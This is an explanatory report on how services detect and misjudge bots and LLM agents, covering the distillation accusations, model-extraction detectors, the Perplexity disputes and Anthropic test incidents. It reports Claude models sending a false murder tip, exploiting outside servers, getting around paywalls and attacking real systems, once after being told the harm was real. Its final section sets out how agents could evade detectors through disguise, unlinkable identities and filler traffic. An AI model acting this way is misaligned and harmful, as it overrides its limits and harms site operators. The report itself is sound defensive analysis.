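| Repetitive prompts focused on a few skills | Requests | Someone is collecting answers in bulk |
| Prompts asking Claude to write out its reasoning or grade answers | Requests | The answers would be useful for training a model |
| Identical patterns and synchronised timing across accounts | Requests | One party controls the accounts |
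| Shared payment methods | Billing records | The accounts have a common owner or reseller |
| Request metadata that matched senior Moonshot employees' profiles | Requests, compared with public profiles | Moonshot was involved |
| Timing that matched MiniMax's product roadmap | Requests, compared with public plans | MiniMax was involved |
| The same actors on other companies' platforms | Industry partners | The identification is correct |

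Anthropic could reasonably conclude from the requests alone that someone was collecting training data through a coordinated group of accounts. To name the companies, it also used IP addresses, metadata and what it calls "infrastructure indicators", but it doesn't explain what these indicators were or what the metadata contained.

Anthropic observed one campaign, which it attributes to MiniMax, while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. This suggests that someone was actively managing the traffic and wanted the most capable model available, but an honest customer might also upgrade on the first day.

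### The proxy network

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the three companies used commercial proxy services that resell it, according to Anthropic. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

Mixing training prompts with ordinary questions weakens the evidence in two ways. An account that sends ten training prompts among ninety ordinary questions looks much less repetitive than one that sends only training prompts. Grouping requests by account also becomes misleading, because the ninety questions may come from people with no connection to the company behind the other ten. If Anthropic combines all 20,000 accounts, it can see the repetition again, but it also treats those people as part of the campaign. The proof about pooled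 answers covers the extreme case, in which the log contains no evidence of who receives which answers.

Anthropic had a simpler reason to close the accounts: they broke its terms of service and regional restrictions, regardless of what anyone did with the answers. Closing them would still affect the proxy's other customers, some of whom may only have wanted help with an essay.

### The companies' replies and outside doubts

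None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed, a technology news site, reported the accusation. The dispute grew in July 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models to build its new model, Kimi K3. The American models allegedly included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports a sarcastic reply from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee. According to Xian, Fable 5 became public on July 1 and Kimi K3 came out on July 15, which left far too little time to train a new model on Fable 5. This is a good argument that Kimi K3 didn't rely heavily on Fable 5, but it doesn't address the February accusation, which concerned earlier versions of Claude. Shen also quotes outside experts who called the officials' claims "political" and "reckless".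 They said that the officials hadn't justified the claims and that a model's output isn't copyrighted.

China's Ministry of Commerce said the American accusations "lack any actual evidence", according to CSET's translation of its statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the ministry also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. That argument defends the practice, so it has no bearing on whether Moonshot did it.

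Outsiders can't verify Anthropic's accusations from what it has published. Its February account gives totals and one approximate prompt, but no logs. Publishing more could teach others how to avoid detection and would raise privacy problems. But the accused companies are Anthropic's competitors, and Anthropic uses the findings in the same post to argue for export controls on advanced chips. The evidence may be as strong as Anthropic believes, but readers have to rely on the company's judgement, as they do with most figures from bot-detection vendors.

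### PRADA and the detectors that followed

Researchers began looking for ways to detect model copying long before these accusations. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) designed one of the first general methods, PRADA, mainly for image classifiers. An attacker would send a classifier many images, record its answers and train a copy on them. Attackers at the time usually had few real images, so they made more by altering the ones they had in calculated steps.

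PRADA measures the distance between each new image a client sends and the most similar earlier image that the model put in the same class. For ordinary customers, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Calculated alterations to images produce the same few distances repeatedly, which distorts the curve. Once a client has sent more than 100 images, PRADA runs a standard statistical test of how closely the distances fit a bell curve and raises an alarm if the fit is too poor.

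PRADA detected two kinds of attack on a model that recognised handwritten digits after 120 to 140 images and a third after 5,560, with no false alarms. On a road-sign model, it missed one of the four attacks at the setting that produced no false alarms. A stricter setting caught that attack but raised many false alarms about a simulated self-driving car, because a car approaching a sign sends a series of nearly identical pictures.

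Juuti and colleagues also estimated that an attacker who knew exactly how PRADA worked could hide by adding three to ten times as many dummy images, chosen to restore the bell curve. Needing these extra images makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) warns that PRADA and a later detector, SEAT, may fail against attackers who imitate ordinary queries.

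*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) reports tests of PRADA and SEAT on text. PRADA, in its original form, flagged 51.6% of benign users and 49.0% of attackers. SEAT flagged 14.3% of benign users and 15.0% of attackers. Each detector flagged both groups at nearly the same rate, so its alarms were no use for telling attackers from benign users.

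Liu and colleagues proposed comparing a whole batch of queries with the service's past traffic. Their detector converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates:

discrepancy = average similarity within the batch + average similarity within past traffic − 2 × average similarity between the two

If the batch resembles past traffic, the three terms nearly cancel out. The discrepancy is larger if the queries in the batch resemble one another more than they resemble past traffic. The detector raises an alarm when the discrepancy exceeds 95% of the values it gets from comparing benign batches with one another.

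They tested batches of 1,500 queries with different amounts of attack traffic. For comparison, they also adapted PRADA to work on the same batches:

| Share of the batch from an attacker | Batches flagged by the new detector | Batches flagged by adapted PRADA |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 25.4% |
| 50% | 100% | 66.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

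This is a large improvement, but the new detector needs a lot of queries. In a smaller test with batches of 100 queries, it caught fewer than 5% of the batches in which a tenth of the traffic came from an attacker. It also flags only whole batches, so if a batch mixes many accounts, an alarm doesn't identify the ones responsible.

In one test, attackers who chose their queries to resemble normal traffic reduced detection at the 5% level from 84% to 70%, but the accuracy of their copy fell from 76% to 67%. Liu and colleagues say that stronger attackers could probably do better.

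The detector also depends on clean records of past traffic. When 5% of the supposedly benign records came from attackers, it flagged 62.7% of benign batches and caught only 0.3% of batches with the same 5% share of attack traffic. An operator who had copied a model unnoticed for months could cause this problem.

The low false alarm rate should also be read with caution. If one batch in a thousand came entirely from an attacker, three of every four alarms would be false even at a 0.3% rate. The benign batches in the test came from the same collections as the past traffic they were compared with, whereas a real service regularly gains customers whose questions differ from any it has received. If a hospital started sending medical questions to a model that had mostly answered programming questions, its batches could look at least as unusual as an attack.

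### Honest users who look like abusers

Teams that evaluate language models probably face the greatest risk of being wrongly flagged by these detectors. To compare models, they send the same kind of question thousands of times with small variations, often asking the model to show its reasoning. Running 1,000 test questions ten times each under 15 sets of instructions takes 150,000 exchanges, about the number Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek. Many teams also use one model to grade another's answers against a list of criteria, which Anthropic counts among the signs of distillation. When a new model comes out, an evaluation team has good reason to switch to it within a day.

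An evaluator usually asks a fixed set of questions, whereas someone collecting training data wants as many different ones as possible. Counting distinct questions could therefore help tell the two apart, much as counting distinct phone numbers helped WhatsApp. But some evaluators generate new questions for every test so that models can't have memorised the answers, and counting would not distinguish them from data collectors.

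Academic researchers sometimes have to do what an abuser does. Gegenhuber and colleagues argue that trying enumeration is the only reliable way to find out whether it works. A service can ask researchers to register first, but the Vienna team's experience with Meta suggests why some start without waiting for an answer.

Accessibility tools can also produce these patterns. An app that describes the surroundings to a blind person may send a vision model a stream of nearly identical camera images. The same pattern caused PRADA's false alarms about the self-driving car. A tool that reads shop pages aloud for thousands of customers might use a few shared servers to request every product description, which looks like scraping. Blocking such a tool could shut out people who have no other convenient way to use the service.

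Heavy commercial customers are the most common source of innocent traffic that looks suspicious. A company that sells data analysis might put Anthropic's example prompt at the start of every request its product makes, so the same words would arrive tens of thousands of times a day. A retailer moving its customer list to a new messaging system could look up 200,000 phone numbers in an afternoon. Broken software can also produce such traffic. At the second university in the Araña study, about a third of the login sets that failed often enough to look suspicious came from clients that kept repeating the same wrong password, many of them email programs and calendars that nobody had updated. Islam and colleagues could safely remove these sets because an attacker gains nothing by trying the same wrong password again.

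Large honest customers usually do repetitive work through a few accounts in their own name and pay with a company card. Spreading the work over hundreds of accounts with false details is therefore better evidence of abuse than the repetition. It isn't conclusive, since a person in a country where the service isn't available may use a false address just to get an account, and an agency may legitimately manage hundreds of accounts for its clients.

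Services can reduce these mistakes by verifying unusual customers in advance and giving them higher limits. Attackers then try to get the same privileges. Anthropic reports that attackers most often set up fraudulent accounts through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and it has tightened verification for all three. The many honest evaluators and researchers who apply through these programmes now face stricter checks too.

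## Incidents in which an agent's purpose was misread or disputed

Services rarely find out who sent a suspicious request or why. In a few incidents from 2025 and 2026, some of this information later came out through a lawsuit, a public dispute or the agent's own developer. These incidents make it possible to compare what outsiders concluded from the requests with what insiders knew.

### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

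Perplexity runs an "answer engine", which answers people's questions using web pages it looks up. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the company of disguising its software to enter websites that had refused it. The investigation began with complaints from Cloudflare's customers, according to Corral, Singhal and colleagues in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. These customers had forbidden Perplexity in robots.txt and blocked both of its declared programs, but it could still access their pages.

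Cloudflare bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed. It gave each one a robots.txt file refusing all automated access, and blocked Perplexity's declared programs. When it then asked Perplexity about the sites, the answers described their content in detail.

Cloudflare blocked a declared Perplexity program and then saw requests from a client that presented itself as Chrome on a Mac. The requests came from several networks and from IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range.

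A stray visit to a new website proves little, since the unadvertised domains that Li and colleagues registered each received tens of thousands of requests a month. Perplexity's answers are much better evidence, because it could hardly have described a page unless something had fetched it. The answers also became vaguer when Cloudflare blocked the disguised client, which suggests that the client had supplied the details.

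According to Dataconomy (2025), Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer told TechCrunch that the screenshots in Cloudflare's post "show that no content was accessed", and later that the bot had no connection to Perplexity. The company's fuller reply, *Agents or Bots* (2025), makes two main arguments.

Perplexity argues that its assistant is not a crawler because it fetches a page only when a person has asked a question that requires it, uses the text for that answer, and neither stores the text nor trains models on it. Perplexity points out that Google also gives user-requested fetches priority over robots.txt.

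Cloudflare attributed 3 to 6 million disguised requests a day to Perplexity, on top of 20 to 25 million declared ones. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had counted someone else's traffic. It said the disguised requests came from BrowserBase, a company that provides browsers in the cloud, and that Perplexity itself made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase. If so, Perplexity was responsible for at most 1.5% of the disguised traffic.

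Such a mistake is plausible because BrowserBase's customers presumably share much of the same software and infrastructure, so a fingerprint learned from Perplexity's visits could also match other customers' visits. Corral and colleagues write that they identified the client with machine learning and network signals, but they don't give enough detail for anyone to check the count. In its reply, Perplexity doesn't explain how its answers came to contain the text of the test pages. A company that occasionally uses BrowserBase could have used it to fetch those pages. Cloudflare may therefore have been right that Perplexity got around its blocks but badly wrong about how often.

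The test also doesn't show whether Perplexity was crawling or only answering users, because Cloudflare had asked it about the sites. But answering a user's question doesn't explain why Perplexity disguised its requests. When Corral and colleagues ran the same test on ChatGPT, it read robots.txt and stopped. It also stopped when they removed the refusal from robots.txt and served a block page instead. An assistant working for a user can evidently respect a site's refusal, though Cloudflare and Perplexity disagree about whether it has to.

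Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and started blocking the disguised client. Its evidence was good enough for that decision because it was enforcing a rule against evasion, which applied regardless of Perplexity's purpose. A website cannot tell from the requests whether a person asked for a page or what Perplexity did with the text afterwards, so it has to rely on Perplexity's own account.

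Both companies had money at stake. Cloudflare ends its post by telling readers which of its products block Perplexity. Perplexity needs access to other people's pages to answer questions.

### Amazon and the Comet browser

Perplexity also makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. On Amazon, the assistant works inside the customer's password-protected account. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products in its store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Perplexity declined to add a User-Agent line that would have let Amazon identify the assistant and block it.

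PPC Land reports Amazon's account of what followed. On August 19, 2025, Amazon added a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got past it. On October 31, Amazon's lawyers sent Perplexity the *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), which accuses it of using AI agents to "covertly intrude" into the store. Amazon sued in November.

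When Comet shopped on Amazon, Amazon could see a client using a customer's account, but the client didn't say it was an agent. Amazon must have been able to recognise Comet at least some of the time, because it built a barrier against it. The purpose of the shopping was also clear. According to the complaint, as summarised in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the assistant browsed and bought products at the customers' direction. Amazon objected that it had not given permission itself, whatever its customers had agreed to.

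The lawsuit relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against unauthorised access to computers. On March 9, 2026, a federal district judge ruled that Amazon was likely to win because a customer's permission did not count as Amazon's permission. The judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's protected systems and destroy the data they had collected there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, paused the order before it took effect while considering Perplexity's appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

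The case revealed details that Amazon's logs would not have shown. According to the appeals court's opinion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots in the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating Amazon. Each click therefore depends on both the customer's request and instructions from Perplexity's servers.

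At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested one analogy, in which the customer gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity enters. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," Tung said, according to a report carried by Stockopedia.

In its August 4 ruling, the court instead treated the assistant as "a tool, not a person", so the customer is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, according to McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminals for using an agent. They lifted the order against Perplexity, but limited their holding to the meaning of "access" in this law as applied to these facts. Perplexity could still be liable on other grounds, and Amazon can still set rules for its customers through its terms of service.

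On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). On September 10, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to keep Comet out and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case has returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). As of September 21, no court order kept Comet off Amazon.

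Amazon correctly judged that an agent it had refused access was using its store. Two courts gave opposite answers on whether that agent was an intruder or a customer's tool. Better detection would not have helped the courts, because they disagreed about who is acting when the agent clicks.

In September 2026, Amazon began blocking Meta's shopping agent, Muse, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse keeps these details in secure storage and can use them without seeing them. Amazon can't tell from a login request how Muse handles the password. The request contains a correct password in either case, with no sign of where it was stored or who could read it.

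Constantin also reports Amazon's complaint that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. A customer might use an agent for that reason. When a service calls an agent's effects harmful, it may mean they harm its business, which doesn't necessarily harm its customers.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, the Philadelphia Police Department received a message through a web form for tips about an unsolved murder. The writer recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page and asked the police to get in touch. The department flagged the message as spam and didn't pass it on for investigation.

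Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, sent an invented tip to the Philadelphia police's unsolved murder website during an automated test. The model had to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, and one of those pages had a tip form. Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days later, that its model had sent the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The company published a report two days after that.

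According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the test instructions barred Claude from logging in, creating an account, entering personal data, making a purchase or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. Whoever wrote them had evidently tried to prevent harm but not thought of this case. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

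Ignoring the message was the right decision, and Bonifacic (2026) writes in *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* that it doesn't seem to have diverted police resources. But "spam" was a poor guess at its source. Spammers usually want to sell something or deceive someone, whereas Anthropic wanted to test its model and had no interest in the murder.

It is also unclear how well the same judgement would work on other messages. The tip's writer reported seeing someone "matching the description", but the page contained no description. That is a good reason for doubt, though a real witness might have read one in a newspaper. Suppose a tip line receives 1,000 messages as vague as this one, and five come from real witnesses. A filter that discards all of them would be right 99.5% of the time but would lose all five witnesses. One correctly discarded tip is therefore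 very weak evidence that a filter is good.

The tip was one of several incidents in Anthropic's report. Claude models also exploited software flaws on outside servers and worked around restrictions to get data that sites charged for. A site that saw this could reasonably have treated it as an attack or theft and should have stopped it, but would have been wrong to conclude that a criminal was behind the requests. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

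### Tests that reached real targets

Anthropic had disclosed more serious incidents in July. Several unreleased models had attacked real systems during security tests because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). One model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company's website in four runs.

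A targeted company would have correctly seen a stranger trying to break in, but it could not have seen that the model's instructions described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic has notified everyone affected.

The false instructions don't fully explain the attacks. Anthropic later edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and gave the edited version back to Claude Mythos 5. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and attacked anyway. Anthropic calls the behaviour misaligned but narrow, since the models kept trying to solve their assigned exercises and in some cases tried to stop. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The targets could not see any of this, and it would not have been a reason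 to let the attacks continue.

The Next Web also reports that in another of these tests, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Someone who examined the code could have judged what it would do, but not whether it came from a criminal or a safety test that had gone wrong, and the package deserved removal in either case.

### How far these cases can be trusted

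The false tip became known because the company responsible searched its own records and published what it found. Without that search, the police would have seen the tip only as spam. If the agent had belonged to a smaller operator that kept no records, nobody would have discovered the mistake. Lawsuits and public accusations come disproportionately from large companies with lawyers and press offices. These cases therefore can't show how often services misjudge agents, or whether services wrongly trust agents more often than they wrongly block them.

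Most of the accounts also come from a party with something to lose. Anthropic chose which details of its models' behaviour to publish and how to describe them. The false tip is the best corroborated incident, because the police separately confirmed the date of the message and the spam flag. Each side in the Comet lawsuit could challenge the other's account, but the appeals court ruled on a preliminary record, and Amazon now disputes part of what Perplexity told that court.

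A disputed account can turn into an accepted fact as others repeat it. In the introduction to *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang and colleagues write that Cloudflare "has observed" Perplexity getting around robots.txt by impersonating ordinary users, but they don't mention there that Perplexity denied it.

### One request, several purposes

In all of these incidents, the requests reflected more than one party's purposes. With Comet, the customer gave the task and Perplexity's servers determined the steps. In the police case, Anthropic wanted to test its model, and the model produced a murder tip that Anthropic had not asked for. An outsider can add another purpose through prompt injection.

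Suppose that an assistant logs in to a customer's account at the shoe shop, changes the delivery address and buys an expensive pair of running shoes. Any of four parties could be the reason for the new address:

| Who caused the change | Why | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | The customer is staying with a friend | The customer's message to the assistant |
| The company that runs the agent | It sends all its users' orders through its own warehouse | The company's settings and terms |
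| The model | It picked an old address from the customer's saved list | The record of the model's steps |
| A hijacker | Hidden text in a product review told the agent to use the hijacker's address | The review, and the record of the model's steps |

The shop receives the same two requests each time. It has only one piece of the evidence in the last column, the review on its own website. It could search its pages for planted instructions, though the agent may have read them on another site.

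The address might help a little. If it is in the customer's order history, a hijacker is less likely and a mistake by the model is more likely. If forty accounts have started using the same new address, it could be the agent company's warehouse, or it could belong to a thief who has hijacked forty agents. A fraud system that groups accounts by address would flag both.

Identifying the agent doesn't separate the four explanations either, because all four parties would be acting through the same product.

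The shop can ask the customer to confirm the new address in a message that the assistant can't answer. Because the customer responds directly, this would catch the model's mistake and the hijacker's instruction, and it would let the customer object to the warehouse. It doesn't help if the customer is committing fraud, and it is less convenient for people who used an assistant to avoid such messages.

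It can also be hard to know whom to block when several parties share responsibility for the requests. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster sued RMG, a company whose software let ticket brokers buy up scarce seats. In Goldman's reading, the brokers ran the software, while RMG passed their requests through many IP addresses to make them harder to block. Ticketmaster won, but Goldman asks whether it would have had claims only against the brokers under the reasoning in the Comet case.

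The ticket site has the same problem with its reseller. If the reseller's ten accounts all use one company's shopping agent, blocking the agent also turns away couples who asked it for two seats, while blocking only the accounts lets the company serve the next reseller. To choose sensibly, the site would need to know whether the company helped the reseller avoid the purchase limit or just filled ten ordinary-looking orders. The company's own records are most likely to show this.

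## How adaptive LLM agents defeat each signal

Perplexity got past Amazon's barrier against Comet within 24 hours. When a service blocks clients based on a signal, their operators have a reason to change that signal. Most clients in the laboratory tests had operators with no such reason, so those results may not hold for clients whose operators do.

The underlying idea is older than LLM agents. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied detectors that watch a program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, for example to open a file. One of these detectors, pH, recorded every run of six consecutive calls that a program made in normal use, and treated any unfamiliar run as a sign of an attack. Suppose A is the set of all sequences that the detector accepts, and M is the set of all sequences that achieve the attacker's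 aim. Then

mimicry is possible exactly when A and M have at least one sequence in common.

An attacker can enlarge M by putting harmless filler between the steps that matter, or by replacing a step with an equivalent one. Wagner and Soto tried this on an existing attack that pH detected. Filler alone wasn't enough, because pH accepted no sequence that included three of the attack's steps. They then chose a slightly different attack that didn't need those steps, and their search program found a version that would raise no alarm. It had 135 calls, only eight of which carried out the attack. They checked the sequence against pH's records but did not build a working attack from it.

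The same condition applies to a website. Credential stuffing requires login attempts, and a detector can still detect the failed ones however much the agent browses in between. The ticket reseller's ten purchases are all sequences that the site already accepts, so the reseller doesn't need to disguise them.

A website also has some advantages over pH. It can read what a client types into a form, whereas pH ignored details such as which file a program opened. Wagner and Soto assumed the attacker could study the detector, but a website's rules mostly run on its own servers, so an attacker has to guess them.

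A script repeats the sequence its author wrote, so a person has to rework it whenever a detector catches it. Wagner and Soto needed a few hours to do this once their search software was ready. An LLM agent chooses each step as it goes, so it could in principle rework its own sequence during a visit.

### Eight ways a signal can fail

In most demonstrated cases, people built the evasion into the agent's software. The table lists these cases separately from those in which an agent met a block and found its own way around it.

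| Failure | Signal it weakens | Evidence so far | Has an LLM agent done it by adapting on its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed appearance | Address, handshake, cookies | Demonstrated | Not needed, because it comes with the product |
| Imitated movement and timing | Typing, pointer movement, pauses | Demonstrated | No, people built the imitation |
| Identities the service can't link | Totals per account or address | Proved, and demonstrated on artificial traffic | No |
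| Harmful requests among ordinary ones | Share of suspicious requests | Reported by one AI company, and simulated | No |
| Learning from refusals | Fixed rules and blocks | Demonstrated by human developers | One test of this found no gain |
| Recognised decoys | Contact with a decoy | Demonstrated | Yes, with a list of signs to look for |
| Outdated classifiers | Learned fingerprints | Demonstrated | Not needed, because ordinary updates are enough |
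| Hijacked agents | Identity, account history, permission | Demonstrated in simulations | No, an outsider redirects the agent |

### Borrowed appearance

Addresses and handshakes helped identify scripts because many ran on rented servers and used programming tools whose handshakes differ from a browser's. An LLM agent that runs in its user's own browser has the user's address, an ordinary browser's handshake and sometimes the user's cookies. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, Claude for Chrome sent at least one cookie that a site had set during the researchers' own visits, so a shop would have taken the agent for a returning customer.

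An assistant can defeat these signals without adapting and usually without deceit, since the customer installed it. But a shop that makes login easier for returning customers can't tell from these signals whether the customer or the assistant is acting.

In the same tests, from early 2026, stealth modes often made agents easier to detect. Crawl4AI passed Google's reCAPTCHA and Cloudflare's Turnstile with its normal settings. In stealth mode it failed both, although it got past Cloudflare's free bot protection, which had stopped the normal version. BrowserUse's cloud version passed reCAPTCHA and Cloudflare's bot protection with its normal settings but failed both in stealth mode. The reputation service classed 98% of the stealth version's addresses as belonging to data centres, compared with 2% for the normal version. Fayolle and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was deliberate or a configuration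 mistake.

Crawl4AI's disguise also made it detectable, because it reported a browser permission setting that isn't in the standard and falsely indicated that it had arrived from other websites. But these are faults in particular products, and their developers can fix them.

In *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) tested a more carefully disguised agent. Its browser gave consistent information about itself, and it moved the mouse and typed much like a person. It got access to the page in 71 of 80 benchmark tasks (89%) on protected live websites. In the benchmark's published results, the best product had managed 77% and an ordinary automated browser without a visible window 2%, but those results were older, so the sites' defences may have changed in between. The benchmark measures only whether the site served the page, not whether the agent could then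 have abused the site unnoticed.

Even when an agent disguises its browser this well, a service can still use the account's history and the content and order of the requests, none of which depends on how the browser looks.

### Imitated movement and timing

Simple scripts click without moving the pointer and type faster than any person can. The agents in most of the laboratory tests did much the same, which is how Wang and colleagues' classifier recognised them almost perfectly.

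Nilforushan and colleagues ran the published version of that classifier on their own agent. It never classified the agent as human when the agent used ordinary automated input, but did so in all 30 sessions when the agent used generated mouse movement and typing. Mouse movement alone had nearly the same effect, and so did a publicly available movement generator. The classifier had evidently learned to detect agents by how little they move the pointer and had not learned to recognize human movement.

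This is strong evidence that a nearly perfect laboratory score can collapse when someone tries to defeat the detector. However, the researchers designed the imitation in advance rather than leaving the agent's language model to work it out. Human-like input also didn't hide the browser's own signs of automation, so the agent passed every check the researchers ran only when it disguised both its input and its browser.

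Some differences in timing remained. On a form that revealed new fields as the visitor filled in earlier ones, the agent took 3.3 to 4.2 seconds to respond to a new field, while people took 2.2 to 9.0 seconds. A person may answer one question at once and stop to think about another, while the agent's pauses partly reflect how long its model takes to plan the next step. The difference is worth testing as a signal, but five runs by the agent and six by people are too few to show how reliable it is.

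Detectors trained on older, cruder imitations scored about 0.5 on the new agent's typing and mouse movement, no better than guessing. Retraining on the new agent's own output raised the scores to 0.68 for typing and 0.72 for mouse movement, still below the original accuracy. These scores are for short samples, and a longer visit could provide stronger evidence, but a site that blocked visitors based on these scores alone would turn away many human visitors.

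A separate experiment by Lugoloobi and colleagues was more favourable to defenders. Their classifier for identifying models relied mostly on timing, so its F1 fell sharply when they added random delays between the agents' actions. It recovered most of its accuracy after they retrained it on visits with delays, and it then relied more on what the agents did, such as where they clicked and how often they followed links. Random delays therefore give an agent little protection against a site that can train on delayed visits.

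### Identities the service can't link and requests that blend in

Limits on requests per account or address work against a script that sends everything from one. They work less well when a script uses many addresses, but its requests still tend to look alike. Islam and colleagues could link the 843 addresses used in an attack on a university partly because so many of the passwords came from known breaches. An LLM agent could word each request differently and take a different route through the site under each identity, leaving far fewer similarities to link them by.

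The proof by Sun and colleagues covers the extreme case, in which the identities leave no trace of their connection. In their experiments, the researchers decided how the attacker would use its identities, so it is still a prediction that an agent would split up its own work to avoid a limit. A service can still make new identities harder to obtain or look for evidence outside the request record.

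The share of a client's requests that look suspicious is another signal, and it helps identify a script that does only one thing, like the fake assistant that visited only a marketplace's sign-in page. Mixing harmful requests with ordinary ones defeats this signal. The proxy network that Anthropic described mixed suspected distillation traffic with other customers' questions. An LLM agent could generate its own ordinary requests, since it can browse a shop plausibly without a script for each page.

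Adding harmless requests hides malicious ones much better from a detector that measures their share of traffic than from one that counts them. Suppose a client makes 20 failed login attempts with stolen passwords. If it also reads 980 product pages, login attempts are only 2% of its requests, and a detector that measures shares may let it through. A detector that counts failed logins still finds 20. WhatsApp's new limit also applies to a total, the number of different accounts a user looks up, so unrelated requests don't affect it.

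To get past a check on total attempts, the client has to spread them over identities the service can't link. Filler requests also cost money, because an LLM agent uses model time on every page it reads. For an attacker who wants to try millions of passwords, a fiftyfold increase in requests could cost more than the accounts are worth.

### Learning from refusals

When a site refuses a script's requests, the script's developer has to work out the site's rules from those refusals. Lee and Elmore write that bots now adapt within hours or even minutes, which is consistent with Perplexity's quick update to Comet. Neither their claim nor the Comet update shows a language model doing the adapting.

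Fayolle and colleagues came closest to testing that. In 222 visits, their permissive prompts also let the agents change their identifying traits, but this did not raise the overall success rate. Nearly all the agents could correctly report their exact browser version when asked, but nothing suggested that they used this knowledge to change what they told the site.

Some agents reacted to being stuck. ChatGPT Agent sometimes checked how its browser identified itself, using either an outside website or a terminal. That is a sensible first step in working out why a site refused a visit, but it didn't lead to a successful disguise.

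This result supports only limited conclusions. The prompt told the agents to give up on access after 15 seconds or one retry, which left almost no time to learn anything. Some of the agents that failed had refused to get around a CAPTCHA for safety reasons, so the test partly measured their willingness. The test also used models available in January and February 2026, and newer ones are much more capable. A different experiment would have to test what a willing agent could learn from a hundred refusals over a day.

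Some Claude models got around paywalls in Anthropic's tests, so LLM agents can find ways past some obstacles without anyone planning it. This is only indirect evidence about bot detection, because an agent can get past a paywall without looking like a different client.

### Varying the response to a suspected bot

Lee and Elmore, who propose random responses to suspected bots, call the difficulty with fixed refusals the "Bot Antibiotic Problem".

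Suppose a site suspects every client that reports a certain screen size. If it always blocks them, a developer who changes the size and gets in has learned the rule in two visits. If it blocks a third of them, challenges a third and admits a third, getting in once no longer proves that the new size is safe. A client still under suspicion would get in four times in a row only about 1% of the time, since (1/3)⁴ is 1/81, so the developer now needs about four successful visits to be as sure as one visit made them before.

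An agent can still infer from a refusal that the site suspects it, because the site refuses only clients it suspects. To hide this too, the site would have to refuse some clients it doesn't suspect.

Under random admission, a client can also improve its odds by retrying. If it has a one-in-three chance of getting in on each visit, it has about an 80% chance of getting in at least once in four visits. The site can prevent this by deciding once for each client and keeping that decision, but a client that returns under a new identity gets a new draw. Retries also removed most of the defender's advantage in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

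The cost to wrongly suspected users depends on what the site would have done instead. In the earlier example of a shop with 10,940 flagged sessions, 9,990 were benign. A random three-way split would block 3,330 of these and challenge another 3,330. With the same invented costs, the results would be:

| Response to flagged sessions | Benign sessions blocked | Net gain to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Block all | 9,990 | −$28,800 |
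| Choose at random between blocking, challenging and admitting | 3,330 | $15,570 |
| Challenge all | 0 | $75,510 |

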